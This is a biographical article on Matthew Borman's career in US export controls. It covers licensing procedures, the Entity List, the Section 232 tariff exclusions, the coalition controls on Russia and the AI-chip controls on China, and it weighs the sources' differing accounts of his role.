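# Matthew Borman: Career in US Export Controls

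## Education and first years as a Commerce Department lawyer, 1992 to 2001

Matthew S. Borman is an American lawyer who spent more than thirty years at the US Commerce Department working on export controls, the rules on which goods and technology may leave the United States and who may have them. He joined the department in 1992, and from 2001 to 2025 he was a senior career official at its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that writes and enforces the rules for commercial technology. He now works at the law firm Akin and, part-time, at the think tank CSIS. The political appointees who set policy at BIS left with their presidents, while Borman stayed and did much of the work of turning their decisions into regulations. Alan Estevez, who led the bureau under President Biden, said Borman was the first person he turned to after a policy decision. That praise comes from a profile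 by Service to America Medals, an awards programme for federal employees, and is probably somewhat generous, but carrying out appointees' decisions was the purpose of Borman's post.

### How the controls work

In the same profile, Borman said the job was to "keep the good stuff from the bad guys". The agency has two main units. Export Administration makes policy and handles licences, and Export Enforcement investigates violations. The agency was called the Bureau of Export Administration until April 2002. The Commerce Department said it changed the name because the agency also had other duties, such as protecting critical infrastructure, and that its activities would stay substantively the same. The State Department handles most weapons exports, and the Treasury runs economic sanctions.

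Commerce deals mainly with dual-use items, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and military or weapons uses. Borman gave advanced semiconductors as an example in a 2024 Federal News Network interview, *This fed is helping stop weapons from going towards Russia’s war efforts*. Commerce controls these items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whose main instrument is the export licence, a government permission for a particular shipment or transfer. Most exports need no licence. Licensed dual-use trade came to about 1.7% of all US exports in fiscal year 2008, according to a 2010 Congressional Research Service report, *The Export Administration Act*. BIS approved 84% of the applications it reviewed that year, refused 1%, and returned nearly all the rest without a decision.

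Suppose a company in Texas wants to sell a gravity meter abroad. Geologists use the instrument to look for oil by measuring tiny differences in gravity, and missile builders are also interested in it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five questions the company has to answer.

To classify the instrument, the company looks for it on the Commerce Control List, a long catalogue of technical specifications. A sufficiently accurate gravity meter belongs under entry 6A007, which BIS controls for reasons of national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. If the instrument had met no specification on the list, it would have fallen into a residual class called EAR99.

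A chart of destinations against reasons for control shows when a company needs an export licence. An X where the two meet means that it needs one, unless one of the standing exceptions applies. The same instrument may therefore need a licence for one country but not for another.

Exports to foreign organisations and people on the Entity List need a licence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often refuses. BIS first published the list in February 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to include activities against US national security or foreign policy interests. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), officials most commonly start with a presumption of denial when they review licence applications.

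If the company knows that the buyer wants the instrument for a nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons project, it needs a licence whatever the chart shows. This "catch-all" control, which dates from 1991, also covers goods that are not on the Commerce Control List, so an ordinary pump can need a licence because of the factory it is going to.

Even if the sale looks harmless, the company may have to avoid dealing with someone who supports a weapons project in another way, such as by financing it or forwarding its freight.

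If the company does have to apply, an executive order of December 1995 gives Commerce nine days to begin acting on the application, usually by passing it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy may each review it and have thirty days to recommend approval or denial. When they disagree, the case can go through two committees of officials to a board of cabinet secretaries, and then to the president.

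The foreign direct product rule applies US controls to some goods made entirely abroad. It covers certain items made directly with US technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment was itself made with US technology. A chip from an Asian factory can therefore need a US licence to go to a third country, depending on the chip, the destination and the buyer. The rule has existed since 1959. It has broad reach in the chip industry because, as Borman told Federal News Network, practically every integrated circuit of significance depends on US software or technology, or on a US tool.

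### From history to trade law

Borman took a bachelor's degree in history at Northwestern University and a master's at Northeastern University, also in history according to CSIS's *Matthew S. Borman*. He worked for a time as a tennis pro, and has said that taking American teenagers to tournaments in Europe led to his interest in foreign policy. Akin's *Matthew S. Borman* dates his New York University law degree to 1988.

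For about four years before he joined the government, Borman worked at a Washington law firm. He represented clients in trade, regulatory and pro bono matters, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Matthew S. Borman*. He recalled having only "a little bit of exposure" to export controls there.

In 1992 Borman joined the Office of Chief Counsel for Export Administration, whose lawyers served the Commerce Department's export control bureau, and he stayed about eight years. According to an official biography from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2001), he worked on attempts to revise the Export Administration Act, investigations by Congress and government auditors, Freedom of Information Act requests, and cooperation with other countries on export controls. This work took him through most of what the bureau did, including the question of whether a proper statute supported its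 rules.

### A law that kept lapsing

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. In the Export Administration Act of 1979, Congress delegated part of that power to the president until a fixed date. It had been setting such expiration dates since it extended wartime export controls in the 1940s. From the late 1970s, it increasingly let them pass without renewing the president's authority.

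When Congress let the Export Administration Act lapse, presidents kept its regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which allows them to regulate trade after declaring a national emergency. They declared the lapse itself an emergency. Clinton (1995), in *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on the Lapse*, described a threat to national security, foreign policy and the economy "caused by the lapse of the Export Administration Act of 1979".

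When Borman arrived, the regulations were in force under an order that George H. W. Bush had signed in September 1990. Congress passed short extensions of the Act in 1993 and 1994. After the second expired in August 1994, an order from Clinton kept the regulations in force for six years. In November 2000 Congress revived the Act until August 2001, after which the regulations again relied on emergency powers. Apart from those months, the system ran on emergency powers for nearly 24 years, until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021).

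The House passed a full rewrite of export control law in July 1996, but the Senate committee that received it took no action beyond holding a hearing. According to *Running on Empty* (Segall 1998), officials and companies put little effort into structural reform the next year because they had so little hope of it. In September 1999 the Senate Banking Committee approved another rewrite 20 to 0, but the full Senate never acted on it because several senators feared for national security. A similar bill passed the Senate 85 to 14 in September 2001, after Borman had left the legal office, but died in the House.

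Exporters argued that controls were pointless when a buyer could get the same item from Germany or Japan, and that they hurt only American firms. Their opponents thought that loosening controls had already helped foreign militaries. The bills of 1999 and 2001 intensified the dispute by including a "mass market" test, which took account of whether producers sold an item in large volumes or to many buyers. Industry considered the test common sense, but some members of Congress thought it could free sensitive technology from controls wholesale.

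Borman's share of this effort is hard to determine. CSIS credits him with "leading legislative attempts" to update the Act, while Akin describes him as "involved in updating" it. The official biographies list these attempts among his responsibilities but name no bill. Congress enacted no rewrite while he was in the office, so "attempts" is accurate.

The lapses caused practical problems for the bureau's lawyers and agents. According to the Congressional Research Service, agents lost their police powers when the Act lapsed and had to become special deputy US marshals to do their jobs. The emergency law also carried lower penalties and had no explicit provision for keeping licence applications confidential, even though companies described their technology and customers in them.

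The bureau could still rewrite its own regulations, and in May 1995 it proposed reorganising the whole of the EAR in clearer language (Bureau of Export Administration, 1995). It directed public comments to the deputy chief counsel in Borman's office. The new version appeared in March 1996 and introduced the step-by-step guide that the Texan exporter would follow. Borman's biographies do not mention the rewrite, so it is unclear whether he worked on it.

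### Auditors and investigators

Borman also handled inquiries from congressional committees, the General Accounting Office (Congress's auditors) and the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog. Akin states that he "led" these responses but doesn't date or name any. Commerce faced scrutiny in those years over exports of satellites and computers. It had taken over licensing of commercial satellites in late 1996. In 1998 a congressional inquiry, the Cox Committee, found that US satellite makers had improperly passed missile design information to China while analysing failed launches. Congress returned satellite licensing to the State Department from March 1999. The Clinton administration also repeatedly raised the computing power at which an exported computer needed a licence, and Congress responded with a law requiring notice of each change and checks on the more powerful machines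 after delivery.

### Export control laws for new states

The end of the Soviet Union left new countries with weapons expertise, sensitive materials and, in many cases, no export control law. The Bureau of Export Administration set up a team in early 1994 to help them, and the Chief Counsel's office supplied lawyers. In March 1998, for example, officials from the bureau, the Chief Counsel's office and the Customs Service's legal staff spent five days in Tbilisi reviewing a draft law with Georgian officials and members of parliament. According to the bureau's *Nonproliferation and Export Control Cooperation*, Georgia then enacted a law that took effect that September, the first of its kind in the Caucasus.

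The pattern was similar elsewhere. Ukrainian officials and legislators brought a draft to Washington for comment in December 1997. Kyrgyz officials wrote one after a first legal exchange in 1997 and returned the following June to review it. Kazakhstan already had a law, but amended its criminal code after a March 1998 visit during which the Americans pressed for regulations and penalties to support it. The bureau and its partners held 31 workshops in fiscal year 1998 and 42 the next year. Some covered software for tracking licence applications, and others taught officials how to build a control list or persuade factories to police themselves.

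Service to America Medals dates Borman's part in this work to the mid-1990s, and CSIS says the work included former Warsaw Pact countries as well as former Soviet republics. The bureau's reports identify the lawyers by office, not by name, so they don't show whether Borman took part in the Tbilisi meeting. There is good evidence that he did this kind of work, though, because the biography from his early days as a deputy already lists cooperation with other countries.

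Critics in the United States argued that the country lost credibility by urging Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan to strengthen their export control laws when its own, the Export Administration Act, had expired. The Bureau of Export Administration reported for fiscal year 1999 that two members of the Russian Duma brought a draft Russian bill to Washington and attended a congressional hearing on the Act during their visit.

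### Enforcement cases

Borman's last post in the legal office was acting chief of its Enforcement and Litigation Division. He advised the bureau's enforcement unit, including on the adjudication of administrative cases, which are civil cases that the bureau brings itself. The Justice Department handles criminal prosecutions.

A case usually begins with the bureau's agents, who may visit a foreign buyer after delivery to check that the goods are where they should be. If the agents find a violation, the bureau can send the company or person a charging letter setting out the alleged facts and the regulations at issue. The recipient may settle, as many do, or contest the charges before an administrative law judge, who hears cases within the executive branch. The judge recommends a decision, and the under secretary who heads the bureau makes the final one. The outcome can be a fine, a denial order,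 or both. A denial order bars the recipient from taking part in exports under the EAR. It may hurt a trading company more than the fine, because other firms are barred from helping the company get around it.

Akin credits Borman with "leading dozens of significant enforcement actions" but gives no cases or dates, and the claim may also cover his later career. The official biographies say his role in the division was to give legal advice.

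He moved to the policy side at the start of 2001, as deputy assistant secretary for Export Administration. He has said it was a coincidence that George W. Bush's administration arrived at the same time. The Bureau of Industry and Security biography that gives his new title is dated 26 February 2001, but it uses an agency name that Commerce adopted only in 2002, so someone must have revised the text later.

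## Running export policy as a senior career official, 2001 to 2025

Borman told Federal News Network that as deputy assistant secretary he held a career job but reported directly to political appointees. His immediate superior was the assistant secretary for Export Administration, who ranked below the under secretary who heads BIS. Borman oversaw the offices that processed licences, drafted regulations and studied the defence industry. He served under George W. Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden as the appointees above him changed.

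He also filled in when a job above him was empty. The distribution list in *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent*, a 2021 audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, lists him as acting assistant secretary five days after Biden took office.

His duties went beyond exports. According to AAEI (2023), an association of exporters and importers, he oversaw the bureau's work on the Chemical Weapons Convention and on an agreement with international nuclear inspectors. He was also responsible for Section 232 trade investigations, in which Commerce examines whether imports threaten national security.

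### When departments disagree about a licence

If the Defense Department wants to refuse a licence for the Texan company's gravity meter and the State Department wants to grant it, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750* requires Defense to give its reasons and cite the statute and regulation that support them. A department that misses the 30-day deadline counts as having no objection.

The dispute goes first to the Operating Committee, where officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy make recommendations. The chair, a Commerce civil servant, normally decides alone, within 14 days of the deadline for those recommendations. A department that disagrees has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, and the appeal must come from a Senate-confirmed official or someone acting in such a post. The assistant secretary for Export Administration chairs that committee,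 which votes within 11 days. If the vote is tied, the Operating Committee chair's decision stands.

The head of a dissenting department can then appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, under the commerce secretary, and after that to the president. Officials are supposed to settle the application or send it to the president within 90 days, not counting some delays, such as time spent checking a foreign buyer.

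In Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce’s Operating Committee*, Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the committee from 2015 to June 2021, said about 1% of applications reach it. Thea Rozman Kendler, Biden's assistant secretary for Export Administration, gave similar figures for 2023 in remarks that the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter published. The bureau processed nearly 40,000 applications that year. The Operating Committee heard 614, the advisory committee reviewed 45, and none went to the board.

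Critics in Congress have suspected that Commerce uses its position to overrule Defense. In 2021 House members considered an amendment that, in Kim's view, would have let a single department dominate. Kim wrote that the chair departed from Defense's advice only when the facts or the regulations didn't support a refusal. Kim was defending decisions made in the job, and outsiders can't easily check this claim because the committee meets in private and companies learn the outcome but not the details.

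Akin (2025) describes Borman as responsible for the bureau's part in this process. The regulations give the deputy assistant secretary no vote in it, but when Borman was acting assistant secretary, he held the post that chairs the advisory committee.

### Adding and removing names on the Entity List

A different committee, the End-User Review Committee, controls the Entity List. Commerce chairs it, and State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury are also members. Any of them can propose a name, and the members normally vote within 30 days. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a majority can add an organisation, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. One department can therefore keep a company on the list unless another appeals, through the same process as for licences, and wins.

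The bureau added 466 entries to the list in 2023. A listed party can ask to be removed, as the rule that widened the grounds for listing explicitly stated (Federal Register, 2008). The party writes to the committee's chair with its reasons, the departments vote, and the deputy assistant secretary signs the reply, which is final within the agency. The same official signs letters notifying a party individually of a restriction when the committee prefers not to publish it. Borman's post therefore involved signing these decisions, but the signatures don't show which way he had argued.

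### From decision to regulation

A final vote on an Entity List entry also clears it for publication, and BIS only has to draft the text. Other changes to the EAR go through a separate review among the departments.

Borman told Federal News Network that officials start by deciding what to restrict, then work out how to write the restriction, and then take it to allied governments. The bureau has its own engineers and scientists, many of whom have worked in companies or at the Defense Department. They consult other departments and the intelligence agencies, and use trade data to see which imports a country depends on. Committees of technical advisers meet with the bureau about four times a year, which alerts it to new technology and lets industry raise objections.

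After the departments agree on a text, BIS can publish it as a proposal or put it into force at once. The 2008 rule on the Entity List began as a proposal in June 2007 and took 14 months to become final. An interim rule takes effect first, and BIS revises it later if necessary. Kendler counted 45 published rules in 2023, totaling thousands of pages.

### The Export Control Reform Act

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), passed in August 2018, was the permanent law that Borman's old legal office had sought without success. It ended the reliance on emergency powers and required the government to identify and control "emerging and foundational" technologies that matter to national security. The Operating Committee decides disputes over those technologies by vote, although its chair can usually decide alone in other disputes.

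Estevez told Service to America Medals that Borman worked with Congress to draft the law, and CSIS describes his role in the drafting as central. Borman probably did take part, since he was the bureau's senior career official and a lawyer who had worked on the earlier attempts. But Estevez was not at Commerce in 2018, and neither account identifies a provision that Borman wrote.

The law's instruction on new technologies was hard to carry out. Three years later, Kim observed in a Bass, Berry & Sims publication that the government still had to make progress in identifying them. In 2024 Kendler was reorganising the bureau, partly to give that work a permanent place in it.

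### Allies, India and Cuba

Borman's biographies also credit him with loosening controls. The Obama administration's Export Control Reform initiative, which is separate from the similarly named 2018 Act, moved many less sensitive military parts from the State Department's control to Commerce's. Commerce could then allow exports of many of these parts to close allies without a licence for each sale. For example, an American supplier might no longer need to apply each time an allied air force ordered a replacement aircraft part.

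In 2018 Commerce moved India into the group of countries with the widest access to this licence exception, known as Strategic Trade Authorization. Companies in India could also use the "validated end user" scheme, under which BIS vets a foreign company once and suppliers can then ship it approved items without individual licences. In 2024 Kendler used a company operating in India as the example, and pointed out that the approval, unlike a licence, has no expiry date.

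The opening to Cuba was narrower. From January 2015, American companies could send certain tools, supplies and building materials to private Cuban businesses and farmers without a licence. The change was meant to help people who worked outside the state, and the broader embargo remained.

CSIS says Borman played a central role in all three policies. According to his Bureau of Industry and Security biography, he "led updates" to the reform initiative and developed "secure trade policies with Cuba". These were presidential decisions, and his work on Cuba in particular was probably to turn the president's decision into workable rules.

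### Half a million tariff decisions

Borman's part in the steel and aluminium tariffs is easier to document, because the job description put the final decisions in his office.

In April 2017 the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, opened Section 232 investigations into steel and aluminium imports. BIS ran the investigations, which CSIS says Borman led. Ross concluded that the imports were weakening American producers enough to threaten national security, and he recommended restricting imports until US plants were running at 80% of capacity. In March 2018 President Trump imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, initially exempting Canada and Mexico.

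The tariffs also affected American manufacturers that needed foreign metal. A company could ask for an exclusion if US producers didn't make the product in sufficient quantity or quality, or if there was a national security reason. BIS posted the request online and gave American producers 30 days to object. If one did, the International Trade Administration (ITA), another part of Commerce, studied the technical arguments and recommended a decision. The deputy assistant secretary for Export Administration then issued the decision, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General.

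CSIS credits Borman with issuing about 500,000 of these decisions. If that figure covers the life of the programme, from March 2018 to February 2025, he averaged nearly 300 every working day. He can't have studied many of them closely. Contractors checked the forms, and staff produced decisions from standard templates.

The tariff exclusion system struggled from the start. The Government Accountability Office's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2020) found that Commerce had received over 106,000 requests by November 2019 and rejected more than 19,000 for incorrect or incomplete information before considering their merits. Commerce missed its own time limits on about three quarters of its decisions, and 841 took more than a year. It approved two thirds of requests, but a company's chances were much worse if an American producer objected.

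The inspector general was more worried about fairness. *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019), from the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, describes more than 100 meetings and calls between officials and interested companies, none with an official record of what was discussed. BIS also changed a test for screening requests within days of hearing from a producer that objected to those requests. It reconsidered several approvals when an objector asked, although the rules allowed no appeal. The investigators found no evidence that it reversed those approvals. The following month, BIS told staff to record and publish any discussion of a request's merits.

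The full audit in 2021 covered 115 contested requests. In 41, ITA recommended refusal because it judged American supply sufficient, even though the objecting producer had given no figures for its plant's capacity or use. In 67, ITA did not explain in writing how it had judged supply. One company said it paid more than $40 million in tariffs on tinplate after Commerce denied its request, while the American producer was still running trials to show its product was good enough.

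The auditors found that BIS had generally followed its procedures and that ITA had not. This is only a partial defence of Borman's office, because BIS usually accepted ITA's advice and issued the refusals. BIS also changed decisions it had already posted online without telling the public. In one case it approved one million kilograms of steel instead of the correct 2.5 million, and nobody noticed the error until the audit.

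Commerce replied that the audit relied on old data and a small sample, and that importers should expect to pay a tariff the president had imposed for national security. BIS still broadly accepted all three recommendations addressed to it, while ITA accepted two of its four. In December 2020, Commerce clarified by rule that an American producer had to be able to deliver within eight weeks or, failing that, sooner than the foreign supplier. Commerce also created general exclusions for certain products, so importers no longer had to apply for them one by one.

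GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2021) found that Commerce had not updated its public guidance to reflect these changes. GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2023) found that importers had used only a small proportion of the quantities BIS had approved. BIS had started requiring companies to certify that they expected to use the full amount, but had not checked whether this reduced unnecessary requests.

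GAO had also asked Commerce to review whether the tariffs worked. BIS reported in April 2023 that the steel tariff had largely achieved its aim and the aluminium tariff had partly done so, with mixed effects on manufacturers that used aluminium. The review was not independent, because BIS had led the investigations behind the tariffs.

Companies could sue when Commerce refused their exclusion requests. Williams (2020) reported in *USCIT Orders Commerce to Explain Denial of JSW Exclusion Requests* that the Court of International Trade sent twelve refusals of JSW Steel's requests back to Commerce because they were "devoid of explanation". The government stopped considering exclusions in February 2025, but the lawsuits continued. Commerce won *Prysmian Cables and Systems, USA, LLC v. United States* (2026) in the same court. In August 2026 the court sent back a refusal involving stainless steel,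 according to Dress (2026) in *US trade court remands Commerce on Section 232 exclusion process*.

### The coalition against Russia

About a week before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Borman and a senior engineer from the bureau flew to Brussels to discuss export controls with the European Commission. They expected to stay two days but stayed a week. "The concept is simple, but as usual, the devil's in the detail," he told Federal News Network. The Commission needed the agreement of all 27 member states, each with its own export control officials, so the Americans also had to work with the main technology exporters, such as Germany, France and the Netherlands.

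On 24 February the United States restricted exports of a wide range of technology to Russia, including microelectronics, which Borman said were a particular focus because Russia depended heavily on foreign supplies. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to cover more goods made abroad with American technology. Countries that adopted similar controls were exempt from that extension. This gave them a practical reason to join, because their companies would answer mainly to their own governments rather than to Washington.

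Later restrictions extended to ordinary industrial goods that had never been on the US control list. The allies identified these goods by the international customs codes that traders already put on their paperwork, according to Kendler. The coalition also helped the allies get around the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that agrees on common controls, because Russia is a member and had blocked new controls for two years.

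Sources differ on the size of the coalition. Borman gave 39 countries in 2024, including the United States. Akin counts the same group but leaves out the United States, which makes 38. Service to America Medals gives 36, which may be an earlier count or a mistake. Some descriptions say "over 30", which is consistent with all three figures but less precise.

Mark Gitenstein, the US ambassador to the European Union, told the awards programme that Borman had built the coalition "from scratch" and that this "had never been done before". The second claim needs some qualification, because Western governments had coordinated controls on the Soviet bloc for decades during the Cold War through a committee called CoCom. But they dissolved CoCom in 1994, and nobody had put together so large a group this quickly before. Borman's trip to Brussels supports the claim that he was closely involved, but he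 can't have assembled the coalition alone, because foreign ministries and leaders also had to decide to join.

The effectiveness of the controls is harder to judge. Exports of restricted goods to countries outside the coalition rose sharply after the invasion, and so did shipments from those countries to Russia. Borman said in 2024 that key items were still showing up in Russian weapons, and that American officials were pressing the intermediary countries to stop the shipments. Estevez compared the controls to an anaconda slowly squeezing Russian industry, and Borman judged that Russia was paying "quite a bit more" for components and waiting longer to get them.

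Borman gave no figures, and both men were describing their own policy. His claim was modest, though, and it is consistent with the diversion he described, since buying through middlemen normally adds cost and delay. It doesn't establish how much less Russia could produce. Borman thought the biggest difficulty was getting the tools to analyse trade between foreign countries, which the United States can't monitor as easily as its own exports.

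### Promotion and the Volcker award

In March 2024 Kendler announced a reorganisation of Export Administration and called Borman a "national treasure". Borman became the first principal deputy assistant secretary, with two deputy assistant secretaries under him. One ran licensing and training for exporters, and the other was responsible for research on new technology, the defence industry and Section 232. A new International Policy Office, also under Borman, took on the growing work with allied governments. By then the bureau was enforcing extensive controls on exports of advanced chips to China.

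Borman's official biography gives 2024 as the end of his earlier post, while Akin's biography of him gives 2023. The official date is better supported, because he still had the old title in June 2023 and Kendler presented the new post as part of the 2024 changes. Akin may be counting only full years.

That spring he was a finalist for the Paul A. Volcker Career Achievement medal, one of the five Service to America Medals categories. The Partnership for Public Service (2024), which runs the awards, announced the 25 finalists on 3 May. Akin's biography lists him only as a finalist. It also lists, without dates, a Presidential Rank Award, three Commerce gold medals and honours from the State Department and the Army.

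The profile for the medal included tributes from people he had worked for. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said "He keeps Americans safe". Bruce Andrews, deputy secretary under Obama, compared him to a Swiss Army knife and thought Borman understood the policy and technology better than anyone in the private sector. Estevez said he had "driven virtually every significant export control policy program over the past 20 years". A year later, Akin used the same words without attribution when it announced that it had hired him.

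## His part in the controls on AI chips for China

From 2019 to January 2025, BIS wrote a series of rules to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them away from China. Borman was the senior career official in Export Administration throughout. White House staff seem to have designed the most important of these rules, and most of the evidence about Borman concerns how BIS drafted and applied them.

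### From one company to a whole country

The first Trump administration started with Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. On 16 May 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates on the Entity List, according to its *Temporary General License* (2019). In Noah Berman and Eliot Chen's history of the controls (The Wire China, September 2025), Gregory Allen of CSIS said that the listing hurt Huawei far less than officials had promised. Suppliers argued that goods that never left American shores weren't US exports.

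In May 2020, BIS responded by extending the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, using its authority under ECRA (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020). This first version covered certain foreign-made goods only if Huawei had designed or produced them, or if they came from Huawei's own technology. A Taiwanese company could still sell Huawei a chip that the company had designed for the general market. In August BIS removed that condition, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Expands the Huawei Foreign Direct Product Rule* explains. The rule then covered such goods if Huawei was a party to the sale, for example as purchaser or end user. BIS listed another 38 Huawei affiliates at the same time, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology*.

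The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* calls the first Trump administration's approach mostly "actor-based", because it restricted named companies. The Biden administration's rule of 7 October 2022 instead restricted types of technology for all of China. BIS justified the rule by citing China's policy of "military-civil fusion". That policy deliberately blurs the line between commercial companies and military programmes, as Kendler (2023) told a House subcommittee in *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*.

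Under the 2022 rule, exporters needed a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips, or computers containing them. The same applied to foreign-made chips if their makers had used certain US technology. A much wider range of chips needed a licence if they were going into a Chinese supercomputer.

BIS also restricted supplies to Chinese factories making processors at the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better, or memory chips of comparable sophistication. These cut-offs appear in Borman's own slides, *Export Administration Regulations (EAR) Updates* (Borman, 2023). Sending these factories any item under the EAR required a licence. Americans also needed one to service equipment there, even if the equipment had no connection to the United States.

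BIS added a foreign direct product rule for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, which Borman's slides described as "much like Huawei". BIS generally reviewed licence applications for China under the new rule with a presumption of denial.

BIS put the rule into force before taking public comments because it feared that Chinese buyers would stockpile. That August, it had privately told Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, that two of its best products, the A100 and H100, now needed licences for export to China.

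### Why Nvidia could sell the A800 for a year

Nvidia soon had a replacement for the A100 called the A800, which it could sell to China without a licence.

The 2022 rule set one limit on a chip's computing power and another on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. A chip needed a licence under this entry only if it reached both. The score for computing power was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip was working on, and the limit was 4,800. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992. It could also exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the other limit.

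For the A800, Nvidia cut the rate of data exchange between chips to 400 gigabytes a second and left the computing power unchanged. The slower exchange was a real handicap for training large AI models, which involves many chips constantly passing results to each other, but the A800 was legal to sell.

In October 2023, BIS dropped the data exchange test. Under the new limits, a chip needed a licence if its score, now called "total processing performance", was 4,800 or more, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. The A800 still scored 4,992, so Nvidia needed a licence to sell it to China.

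BIS also added a test of "performance density", the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have sold several smaller chips, each scoring below 4,800, that together did the same work. A chip with a score as low as 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. The A800, at 826 square millimetres, has a density of about 6.04, so it would have needed a licence under this test too. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt if they scored below 4,800, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*.

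The revision also closed a gap that had let Chinese companies get controlled chips through their foreign branches and subsidiaries without a licence. For certain less powerful chips, exporters had to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days to learn whether they needed a licence. BIS had received 66 of these notifications by late 2024, according to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*.

Kendler told The Wire China that deciding where to draw the line was "a fraught process". She said BIS had done its best with the information it had, but that the information kept changing.

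### Memory chips and the AI Diffusion Rule

In December 2024, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to an AI processor and feeds it data. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to advanced chipmaking equipment made anywhere in the world, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands. Both countries have major equipment makers and had agreed in January 2023, after months of American pressure, to adopt their own controls.

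Two more rules followed in the last days of the Biden administration. One set out extra checks for factories that make and package chips for other companies. There had been reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC might have unknowingly made chips for Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) presented the checks partly as help for these factories.

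The other was the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide, with exceptions. Officials were worried that China was getting chips, or the use of them, through third countries. Estevez later explained in a Wire China interview, *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* (June 2026), that a vetted company in a country that had an agreement with the United States could buy very large numbers of chips. In return, the company had to protect its data centres against hackers and intruders and follow rules on who could use the chips remotely. Estevez said he "wasn't a big fan" of some parts of the rule but thought the method was good.

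Michael Horowitz, a Defense Department official who worked on the Diffusion Rule, told The Wire China that selling more American chips abroad makes it more likely that some will reach China, but selling fewer may leave a market for Chinese companies to fill. It is unclear what Borman contributed to the rule, although he still held the top career post when BIS issued it.

### Who designed the controls

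Accounts of Borman's role differ slightly. A Reuters article carried by Air Freight News, *Trump administration pushes out top China export policy official, sources say*, reported that he "helped execute" efforts under both Trump and Biden to limit China's access to chips. His Bureau of Industry and Security biography says he "oversaw" the controls meant to counter military-civil fusion. His Service to America Medals profile puts the chip restrictions "under Borman's guidance" and calls him the "architect" of strategic trade restrictions more generally.

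Estevez described Borman's role more precisely in the same profile. "You set the strategy," he said, and Borman was the next person to talk to about how to do it. By this account, Borman was important in working out how to carry out the strategy, but others set it.

The Wire China's reconstruction supports this. Berman and Chen spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, and their article doesn't mention Borman. It traces the idea for the controls to analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and at a commission on AI that Congress had set up. They had noticed that China depended on a few foreign suppliers for chips and chipmaking tools. By 2021 several of them had joined the White House, mainly the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. Former officials named one of the group, Tarun Chhabra,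 as a key architect. A former Commerce official said that Chhabra and his colleagues had "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go" with the existing law.

The dates also suggest that the policy was set before BIS began drafting the rule. According to The Wire China, Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. BIS officials told GAO that they received information from the National Security Council in January and began developing the rule that spring. Officials also used the China plan as a model for Russia. At a Christmas party in 2021, national security adviser Jake Sullivan reportedly asked why the United States shouldn't do to Russia what it was planning to do to China.

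According to GAO, Commerce alone drafted the rules, and six other departments reviewed them. BIS consulted Energy Department experts on advanced semiconductors and asked one of its industry advisory committees how to limit disruption to the market. Kendler (2024) said that the bureau's licensing officers, many of them engineers, had worked with the intelligence agencies to map the American and allied technologies on which China depended. She called the results the "building blocks" of the rule. The licensing officers worked in offices under Borman.

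Kendler was speaking for her own bureau and may have overstated its part, since the outside analysts had already written about China's dependence on foreign tools. But knowing about that dependence did not settle which tools should need a licence. The A800 shows how much such details mattered, because for a year one figure for data exchange determined what Nvidia could sell to China. It is unclear who chose that figure or whether Borman was involved.

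BIS couldn't make the final decision on such figures either. For months before the October 2023 revision, officials argued about how powerful a chip Nvidia should be able to sell to China. Commerce, under Raimondo, proposed allowing one "basically equivalent" to the A800, according to one of The Wire China's sources. The other three departments and the White House rejected this. Raimondo supported other parts of the revision, including the controls on Chinese companies' foreign branches. The article doesn't report what Borman advised.

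Borman's political superiors did most of the public explaining. Estevez discussed the 2022 rule at a Washington think tank on 27 October, in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). The next day, BIS posted its own public briefing by Kendler, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022).

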